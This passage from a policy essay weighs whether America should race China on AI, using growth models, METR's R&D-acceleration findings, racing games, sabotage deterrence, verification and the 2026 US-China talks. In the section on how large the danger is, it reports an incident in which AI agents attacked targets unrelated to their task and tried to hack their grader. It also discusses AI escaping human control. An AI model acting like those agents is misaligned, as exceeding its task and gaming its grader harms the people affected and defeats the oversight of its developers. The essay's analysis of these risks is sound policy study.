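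The United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output. But about 15 points of that come from the European Union, so the plan would fail without European governments, and the June order against Anthropic gave them reason to wonder how America would treat them. They might also worry about being left behind later, because if 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to their partners. Davidson answers that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

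No country can make everything it needs. An America that stopped trading would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60 per cent of world output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in about 19 months. The leader might also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms.

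This answer assumes that both sides lose equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the others kept their 40, the leader would have only a third of the total. So a follower that controls a few chokepoints, such as rare earths or chipmaking machines, could have more bargaining power than its size suggests.

### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make, which is one reason Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades.

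AGI would give American companies a strong reason to spread their technology abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. An AI company could earn a great deal by having its systems show German workers how to build advanced robots with machines they already have. The robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the work, German manufacturers might keep most of the gains.

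To stop this, Washington would have to ban sales that made Americans richer. Suppose America would produce 100 and the rest of the world 80 without the sales, but 120 and 130 with them. The sales would raise American income by a fifth but reduce America's share of world output from 56 to 48 per cent. A government that wanted to make its citizens richer would allow the sales, while one that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would ban them and give up the extra 20.

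Davidson concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it deliberately blocked diffusion in this way. He doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their chip controls, or that a small group would try it after seizing power in a coup.

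Even then the lead might not be permanent, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming new resources first, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

### Richer and less secure

In the table above, the smaller economy grows from 20 to 50 in 30 years. Its output depends only on its own starting size, so the larger country's growth does not reduce it. If its population stays constant, its people become two and a half times as rich. The income premise therefore fails even when one country outgrows all the others.

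The security premise becomes much stronger. If the larger country always spends a tenth of its output on its armed forces, it spends 3 at the start, which the smaller country can match with 15 per cent of its own output. After 30 years the larger country spends 30, and the smaller one would need 60 per cent of its output to match it. Three years later the larger country's military budget is five times the smaller country's whole economy.

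The smaller country gains 30 over the first 30 years and the larger one gains 270. If the smaller country counts more than a ninth of its rival's gain as a loss to itself, it would prefer that neither had grown. In the earlier example, with slower growth, the threshold was a third.

Extreme growth in the leading country could still make the follower poorer in some ways. The leader might bid up the price of oil or copper, or undercut the follower's exports and so worsen its terms of trade. It might also end trade that the follower relied on, but that would be a deliberate decision to exclude the follower, which is closer to coercion than to competition.

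Wealth also does not automatically turn into power. Britain's industrial lead helped it force China to open its ports in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, but China had no nuclear weapons then. The American economy is many times larger than Russia's or North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either country. Davidson deliberately leaves military force out of his analysis. To turn economic dominance into a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would still have to defeat its rivals' deterrents or become rich enough to protect itself from them.

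### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If growth is going to feed on itself, the first signs should appear in AI research, where much of the work is thinking and writing code. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study internal data and interview employees. They concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

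Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on an index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

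Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays fixed, progress rises with the square root of the work, so researchers must get nine times as much done to make progress three times as fast. Cotra estimates that they get four to nine times as much done, and that the upper figure may be ten by now because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Cotra writes that if each speed-up leads to another,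 a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

The square root also shows why chips could slow this process down. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. One version of their model implied that this substitution is easy, and the other implied that AI companies need both.

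There are also less dramatic explanations for the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced reasoning models such as o1, and nobody attributed that to AI doing the research. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because the same improvement arrived late. Using OpenAI's data, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting unseen text have been shrinking about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, in which models learn to predict text, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human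 research at once.

If Anthropic's speed-up was a later version of OpenAI's, it is an example of diffusion. Chinese companies may be next, which would weaken the premise that a lead lasts.

Suppose instead that AI has doubled the pace of American research, and that China is seven months behind. If Chinese companies also double their pace once their models are as good as America's were at the start, they will stay seven months behind, though those months will contain twice as much progress. If they never get the speed-up, they will be more than 15 months behind after two years, and the lag will keep growing. They might not get it if they have too few chips to run the AI systems that do the research. American companies have far more computing power, so a Chinese shortage of chips is the most plausible way for a short lead in AI to become a long one.

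### From better models to a larger economy

AI models can improve inside a data center, but economic growth also requires mines, power stations and factories. If half the time needed to develop a new turbine goes to thinking and half to building and testing, AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the pace. AI may also speed up construction, but concrete still has to set and a chip plant takes years to build.

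Davidson estimates that shortly after AGI arrives, the world's stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year. Economic output now takes about 30 years to double. Even doubling in a year would be too slow for some of the more extreme scenarios Davidson considers, such as a single company outgrowing the world during a nine-month monopoly on the best AI. If the company started with $1 trillion of physical capital, it would have to double that every month to pass the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Davidson first thought this unlikely, then decided it was somewhat more plausible because AI might improve a great deal before rivals caught up.

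China may also gain more than America if factories are the bottleneck, because it manufactures so much. Davidson accepts that China could be the country that passes half of world output.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson and three economists, including Halperin, argues that AI's self-improvement could spread to the rest of the economy by speeding up other research and the production of goods. According to their work, as quoted in the blog ChatGDP, fully automating software research, with only 5 per cent automation elsewhere, would lead to a singularity within six years. This model result depends heavily on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

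Most economists expect far slower growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts. At the low end, Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points. At the high end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh estimate that growth would reach 18 per cent a year if machines took over all work within 20 years. A model from Epoch AI predicts growth of 30 per cent a year by 2035, though its lead author doesn't expect that.

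The forecasts differ mainly in how much work they assume AI will do. Acemoglu assumes that it will affect 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years, while the highest forecasts assume that it will eventually do nearly all of them. The low forecasts show how little an economic lead would be worth without the process Davidson describes, but they don't refute him, because they assume that process won't happen. The table assumes that two equal economies would each grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, and that only one uses AI for ten years.

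| Forecast | Growth with AI | Leader's economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.07% | 0.7% larger than the follower's |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | 16% larger |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | 4.3 times as large |
| Epoch AI | 30% | 11 times as large |

Ten years is a very long time to hold a monopoly. If the follower adopted the same AI after seven months and then grew at the same rate, the leader would be only 15 per cent larger than the follower, even in the last row. Very fast growth produces dominance only if the follower stays behind for years or the growth rate keeps rising.

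Living in the leading country would not guarantee a high income either. In Korinek and Suh's forecast, wages fall by about 85 per cent once machines can replace workers. Most people's standard of living would then depend on whether they owned some of the machines or received some of the proceeds.

### A second Great Divergence

Historians call the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by White House economists, asks whether AI will cause another. It cites estimates that AI could raise output by 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over about ten years. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated in 2001 that AI able to do every human task could make the economy grow 45 per cent a year. But the paper excludes such AI from its scope,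 so it does not examine the case in which a lasting divergence is most likely.

Its comparisons of countries give mixed support to the idea of an American breakaway. American companies received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, although the Chinese government was expected to spend about $56 billion in 2025. But the gap between countries was much smaller in models than in investment. Only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, but the one furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by just 11 months. AI use had spread further still, with middle-income countries accounting for half of it in 2024.

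The White House economists write that the administration is "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Davidson's argument implies that these exports would work against dominance in output, because they are one of the main ways followers catch up. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would therefore have to sell much less technology abroad. The exports might still bring America profits, or leverage if it kept control of the computers.

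### How followers might catch up

Catching up could take a long time even if nobody tried to prevent it. ChatGDP gives the example of Mali, where income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Mali grew richer over those two centuries, but industrial technology reached it slowly.

The blog models a future in which the leading economies, including China, automate nearly all work over 15 years and poor countries follow the same path ten years later. As with Davidson's two economies, a fixed delay in years becomes a growing gap in income. After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. Shortening the delay by one year would be worth about $42.6 trillion to them.

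The main reason for the delay is that machines save less money where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves an employer in Seattle $15,000 if it replaces a worker paid $65,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, a worker might cost $2,000, so an employer would lose $48,000 by using the same robot. If the ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times higher in a poor country than in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, the poor country will automate about ten years later. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity.

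These figures compare the poor countries with what they could have had, not with a world without AI. In the model they all end up richer, so the model doesn't support the income premise. But it leaves out two ways they might lose. Investors could move their money to the booming economies, which would make borrowing more expensive elsewhere, and robots could take over the low-wage manufacturing that once helped poor countries develop. Another economist told the author that assuming only a delay may be too optimistic, because many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies.

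The delay should be much shorter between the United States and China, which has high-quality models, reliable power and many factories that already use robots. Rich countries without frontier models can also do a good deal to shorten their own delay. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, describes surveys in which American workers used AI more than European workers did, and companies with better personnel management used it more than other companies. European companies could improve their management on their own, but they would still need the United States to let them buy the AI.

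## Whether racing is the best response to a real threat

Haste can be a bad response even to a real threat. If a Chinese lead in AI would let China coerce the United States, Americans have good reason to prevent one. But an American rush to build AI may lead China to rush too, make war more likely, or produce AI that nobody can control. The haste premise is true only if speed increases security on balance, which depends partly on how China responds.

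### A game between two countries

In this example, two countries, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back. The table gives the value of each outcome to A and then to B, leaving out any danger from the AI itself.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The table's payoffs are based on the security premise, since each country does worst when it holds back while the other races. They also form a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by racing, and the same is true for B, so "they will do it anyway" is a sound reason to race in this game. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

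AI that escaped human control could change the answer, because it would harm both countries whoever built it. Each country's expected loss, *e*, is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do to that country. If racing adds a 4 per cent chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 50, *e* is 2.

One careless project may be as dangerous as two. In that case, a country that races alone gets 4 − *e* and the other gets 1 − *e*, while each gets 2 − *e* if both race. If B holds back, A should do the same once *e* exceeds 1, because the 3 it gets from holding back is then more than 4 − *e*. If B races, A faces the danger anyway and may as well race. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma when *e* is below 1, but above 1 it becomes a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a rabbit alone. The two countries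 can then settle on either holding back or racing, and both are better off if they hold back.

In a stag hunt, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is greater than 1/*e*. A therefore needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that B will hold back when *e* is 1.25, more than 50 per cent sure when *e* is 2, and more than 20 per cent sure when *e* is 5.

If each racer adds its own *e*, two racers get 2 − 2*e* each. Once *e* exceeds 1, A should hold back even if it is certain that B will race, because a second project would add more to A's danger than to its security. A's choice then no longer depends on whether it trusts B.

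A third possibility is that racing is dangerous only if both countries do it, because a country racing alone could be careful. When *e* exceeds 1, this is the game of chicken, in which two drivers drive toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| Source of the danger | Each country's result if both race | Best choice when *e* is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One racer is as dangerous as two | 2 − *e* | Do what the other country does |
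| Each racer adds to the danger | 2 − 2*e* | Hold back |
| Only a contest is dangerous | 2 − *e* | Do the opposite of the other country |

An advocate of racing can answer that domination by a rival would be far worse than a score of 1. If the country left behind gets −9 before counting *e*, then in the stag hunt with an *e* of 2, A should hold back only if it is about 92 per cent sure that B will too, up from 50 per cent. Where each racer adds to the danger, A should hold back against a racing rival only if *e* exceeds 11. The more a government fears its rival, the more danger from AI it will accept. Americans who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War reasoned this way about nuclear war.

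*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) argues that AI competition is a stag hunt because many people can use the same model without using it up. The reward for cooperating, they say, is partly the profit from developing AI together and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. Their argument is persuasive about commerce. But a model that is easy to share doesn't by itself create a stag hunt, because a country might still do best by racing while its rival held back. In hacking and code-breaking, one side's advantage is the other's loss, so the case for a stag hunt there has to rest on the danger of the technology.

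### How large the danger is

People dispute every part of *e*: how likely AI is to escape control, how bad that would be, and how much of the risk comes from hurrying. Someone who thinks AI will be equally dangerous at any speed, or safe at any speed, sees little to gain from slowing down.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 per cent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. An AI system that seeks power may fail to get it, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of disaster. The paper also quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can reason usefully about a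 superintelligence we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that people could not conceive of viruses before modern medicine either, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

More recent evidence comes from the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

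Even that would be a small loss compared with defeat in a war, since $320 billion is 1 per cent of annual American output. The case for restraint therefore depends mostly on worse disasters that nobody has seen, including human extinction. If a country would lose 100 times as much in such a disaster as it gains by racing alone, *e* reaches 1 when racing adds only 1 percentage point to the risk.

A modest improvement in safety can even leave both countries worse off. At an *e* of 1.2, two countries that trust each other hold back and get 3 each. If better safety methods reduce *e* to 0.8, racing becomes just safe enough to be tempting. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma again, so both countries race and get 1.2 each. Safety research is still worth doing, but it cannot replace an agreement.

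### How preparing for a threat can create one

A *security dilemma* arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The other state arms in response, and both may end up in more danger, even if neither wanted to attack. Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An AI model that finds software flaws is hard to classify as either because it serves both purposes.

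Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose a race, that the race might cause a war, and that people might lose control of AI altogether. Any arms race risks defeat and war, but the risk of losing control is new.

They give several reasons why war could become more likely. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two governments may both expect to win a war and refuse to back down. One might not know, for example, that the other had broken into its command systems. Faster weapons also leave less time to think, which could tempt a weaker nuclear power to let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, the "dead hand", to retaliate if its leaders were killed.

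A country that expects to fall permanently behind may also prefer to fight early. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is likely today, because officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. That could change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because both countries depend on its chip factories.

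These are arguments from theory and history, and nobody has measured the risks. Holding back can also be a mistake, because although it reassures a rival that is afraid, it may encourage one that is planning to attack. So a government has to judge its rival's intentions as well as its strength, and a wrong judgement in either direction could be disastrous.

### Why a close contest makes developers careless

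Rendall and colleagues cite the best-known model of carelessness in a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams try to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team has some ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety takes time, so a team's speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins.

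Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and regard losing as no better than a disaster. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win. If it chose 0.5, the follower could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2, and would do so because it would rather win with a dangerous AI than lose to a fairly safe one. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which gives its AI only a 30 per cent chance of being safe. With a lead of 0.1, the chance would be 10 per cent.

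More teams make the contest closer. If abilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the runner-up is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Going from two teams to five also halves the average safety level.

Hostility between teams also makes the race more dangerous. If the follower thought losing was only half as bad as a disaster, a leader that was 0.3 ahead could choose a safety level of 0.6 without provoking it. Describing second place as a catastrophe therefore encourages everyone to cut back on safety. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are may stay cautious.

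Each extra competitor also raises the chance that at least one will wrongly judge a dangerous system to be safe, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 40 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AGI, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

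The model gives some support to people who want an American lead, since a leader who is further ahead can be more careful. Aschenbrenner made this argument for racing in 2024, proposing that the United States build a "healthy lead", use part of it to make AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China not to attack or sabotage the American project, and Washington to care enough about safety to use the lead for it. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

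A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. A government that gains six months on its rival but keeps going as fast as possible has gained no safety. So the argument supports getting ahead by means other than haste, and it contradicts the haste premise once a country is ahead.

### Deterring a rival instead of outrunning it

A country that fears its rival's AI could threaten to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Sabotage might start with secretly spoiling a model's training and escalate as far as bombing data centers. They believe sabotage is fairly easy and that MAIM already describes the great powers' position.

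In the game above, this threat makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose a country that races alone gets 4 if its project survives and 1 if the other side wrecks it. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint if sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time, even when *e* is zero. The proposal's main advantage is that neither country has to trust the other's good intentions.

To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance how they would respond to particular actions, let rivals see some of what happens in their data centers, and build those centers far from cities. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, so the threat of one is easier to believe.

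The proposal depends on recognising a bid for dominance in time. AI improves in many small steps, which are harder to notice than a nuclear test, and the same data center can serve hospitals and train a military model. Cyberattacks might delay a project by only a few weeks. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the threat of bombing was meant to prevent, so leaders who know this may not believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues note that other analysts doubt sabotage would work at all.

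Hendrycks and colleagues write that the United States seriously considered a similar attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear program. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This suggests that a government may accept a rival's dangerous new weapon rather than attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a dash for a monopoly, but they do not ask anyone to stop competing. They want countries to make more of their own chips, use AI in their armed forces and keep advanced systems away from terrorists. A government could therefore accept most of their strategy and reject the haste premise.

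### A dilemma for advocates of racing

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, Scott Alexander argues that if AI is an ordinary technology, even one as important as electricity, being first matters little. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Germany and the United States pioneered the car, yet Toyota is as important today as their carmakers.

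If AI is not an ordinary technology, being first could matter enormously. Alexander thinks this would require a threshold at which AI suddenly starts to improve itself, so that a country with a six-month lead could gain fusion power and starships overnight. But nobody could test and correct a system that changed so fast, and it would probably escape control. The urgent problem would then be *alignment*, making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Alexander complains that many people dismiss alignment because they consider AI ordinary, then refuse any delay because they consider the race decisive.

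The complaint is fair, but AI could fall between Alexander's two cases. An AI system might be good enough to cripple a country's power grid and still obey its owner. A lead of a few months in hacking could then decide a crisis without any sudden leap in intelligence. Differences in growth could also widen the gap between two economies over decades, slowly enough for engineers to keep testing what they build. Alexander allows that AI "might tip the balance of a badly timed war", which is a large exception for people in Taiwan.

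In this middle range, a country has some reason to develop particular abilities quickly, but not to speed up AI in general. For example, hurrying to repair its own networks is much less risky than hurrying to build the most powerful model possible before anyone knows how to control it.

Alexander also argues that it would hardly matter who won the race after a sudden leap, because there would be so much wealth that even Xi would have no reason to mistreat anyone. This argument is much less convincing, because rulers have often harmed people for reasons other than scarcity or fear of revolt. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that AI surveillance could make a dictatorship impossible to overthrow.

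### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei used to think a slowdown made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He cites the Hugging Face incident and a sharp acceleration in AI progress since about the summer of 2026. He attributes the acceleration mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

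Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices. Anthropic has committed to this whether or not others follow. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, because the law restricts some kinds of cooperation between competitors. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the plan would let companies do safety work without giving up the American lead.

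That is difficult with an American lead of the usual size, about seven months. If American companies work at half speed for a year while Chinese companies work at full speed, the Americans make six months' progress, the Chinese make twelve, and the lead shrinks to one month. The lead would therefore allow about a year at half speed, which is at the low end of what Amodei wants.

Chinese companies learn from American ones, so slower American progress might slow them too and make the lead last longer. If they made only nine months' worth of progress in that year, the lead would still be four months. Stronger chip controls could slow China further. Even so, a two-year slowdown would probably eliminate the lead unless China slowed down too.

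China has less reason to join an agreement that keeps it in second place. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 to the United States and only 2.5 to China, *e* would have to exceed 1.5, rather than 1, for China to hold back alongside the United States. Offering to share some benefits of AI or relax some restrictions could make up the difference, but would also reduce the lead Amodei wants to keep.

The White House rejects the plan for a simpler reason. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports Trump's view that slowing down would help China catch up. That is true if the United States slows down alone for long enough. The objection is much weaker against a shared slowdown, or against a few months of extra testing by a country that is more than a few months ahead.

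### Whether anyone could detect cheating

The usual objection to proposals for restraint is that China would promise to hold back and then race in secret. Chinese officials could say the same about the United States. The objection is strong because, in the prisoner's dilemma, a country that expects the other to cheat should race.

Verification reduces the expected gain from cheating. Suppose inspectors have some chance *v* of catching a secret project early enough for the other country to start racing too. A cheater then gets 2 − *e* if caught and 4 − *e* if not, for an average of 4 − 2*v* − *e*. Holding back is better when 2*v* + *e* is greater than 1. If AI posed no danger (*e* = 0), inspectors would need to catch more than half of secret projects. If *e* were 0.4, they would need to catch more than 30 per cent. An agreement can therefore survive imperfect inspection if detection comes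 early.

It is uncertain whether inspectors could do even that. Training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide, but a country could easily hide its work on software and secretly improve its methods while holding back from training large models. Rendall and colleagues also question whether governments would accept such close monitoring. They add that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware, which would defeat a system that only counts chips.

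Inspections could also make developers less careful, because teams in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors take less care when they know how close their rivals are. Inspectors would therefore do best to confirm that a country is keeping to agreed limits without revealing how good its models are. Amodei's embedded evaluators might show how to do this inside companies, though letting METR into an American laboratory is far easier than letting Americans into a Chinese one.

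Some measures need no verification, because they help a country whatever its rival does. A country can protect its models from theft, test them before its armed forces use them and fund alignment research. Rendall and colleagues think the two countries could also share safety research even if every other form of cooperation failed. Whoever then built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it. But some safety methods also make models more useful, so each government would worry about what it was giving away.

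### Whether China is in the same race

The game assumes that both countries want the same prize. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. They see no sign in China of the secrecy and control over technology that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons, and they find that China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of these actors work for technology companies, which benefit when the government fears falling behind.

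The behavior of Chinese companies fits this view fairly well. A country seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would be unlikely to let its best developers give their models away. Chinese customers have also ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows Nvidia to sell them, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He believes China wants to build its own chip industry instead and is probably many years behind. A government that cared above all about reaching superintelligence soon would probably have bought every chip it could get.

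None of this proves that China will stay out of such a race. A secret program would not appear in public statements, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Companies with fewer chips may also be using open models to win users until they can catch up. And China can threaten others without wanting superintelligence, since hacking tools and large numbers of drones would be enough.

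The United States has not behaved consistently either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A year later Trump allowed the H200 sales. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country determined to win regardless of the consequences would not do this. A Chinese planner could find evidence in American policy that the United States is that determined, and also evidence that it isn't.

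If China is mainly trying to spread AI through its factories and armed forces, racing to build frontier AI in America does little to stop it. Racing could also give China a reason to start the race Americans fear. In the stag hunt, reasons to doubt that China is racing are also reasons to think it more likely to hold back, which strengthens the case for testing its willingness through talks.

### What the talks of 2026 produced

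By May 2026, American and Chinese officials were discussing limits on the most powerful models. In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters that "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" needed more transparency. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

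Xi then visited Washington. By 26 September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold more talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but reports no major breakthrough.

In a speech in early November, Bessent said the United States and China would exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they did not commit to slowing development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

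Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but they do not mention a military pledge. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

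Such a pledge would be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether someone must approve its attacks. It may still be useful, because neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake, which gives both a reason to comply. Xi and President Biden made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. An incident channel could also let one government tell the other during a crisis that a cyberattack came from a runaway model and was not deliberate, though the other would have to decide whether to believe it.

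The competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction, and said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments have so far agreed to reduce the risk of accidents while they compete, but have not tested whether either would hold back if the other did.

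Bessent also said in May that he did not think there would be any discussions between the United States and China if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The history of nuclear weapons suggests otherwise. The Soviet Union rejected international control while only the United States had the bomb. In 1972, after it had caught up, it signed its first agreement with Washington to limit long-range missiles.

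## Chip controls, subsidies and deregulation tested against the surviving case

American officials have defended chip restrictions, chip sales, export promotion, subsidies and lighter regulation as ways to win the AI race. Some of these policies conflict, because the sales that earn America the most money can also make China stronger. Whether each policy makes sense depends on which of the four premises it relies on and what it has achieved so far.

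### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its advanced AI chips to China. Turning away customers means losing income, so the commercial case mostly counts against these controls, but the loss is small for the economy as a whole. A rule of November 2026 extended the controls to foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that this could reduce Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2 per cent of American output. Nvidia may not lose that much, because other customers are already waiting for its newest chips.

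The main argument for chip controls has to be that advanced chips would add to China's military power and that China can't soon replace them. This argument relies on the security and lasting-lead premises but not on the haste premise, since the controls don't require anyone in America to hurry. The controls could also protect American income if better Chinese AI would lower the price of the software and services that Americans export. But they could prevent only part of that fall, because American AI is lowering the same prices.

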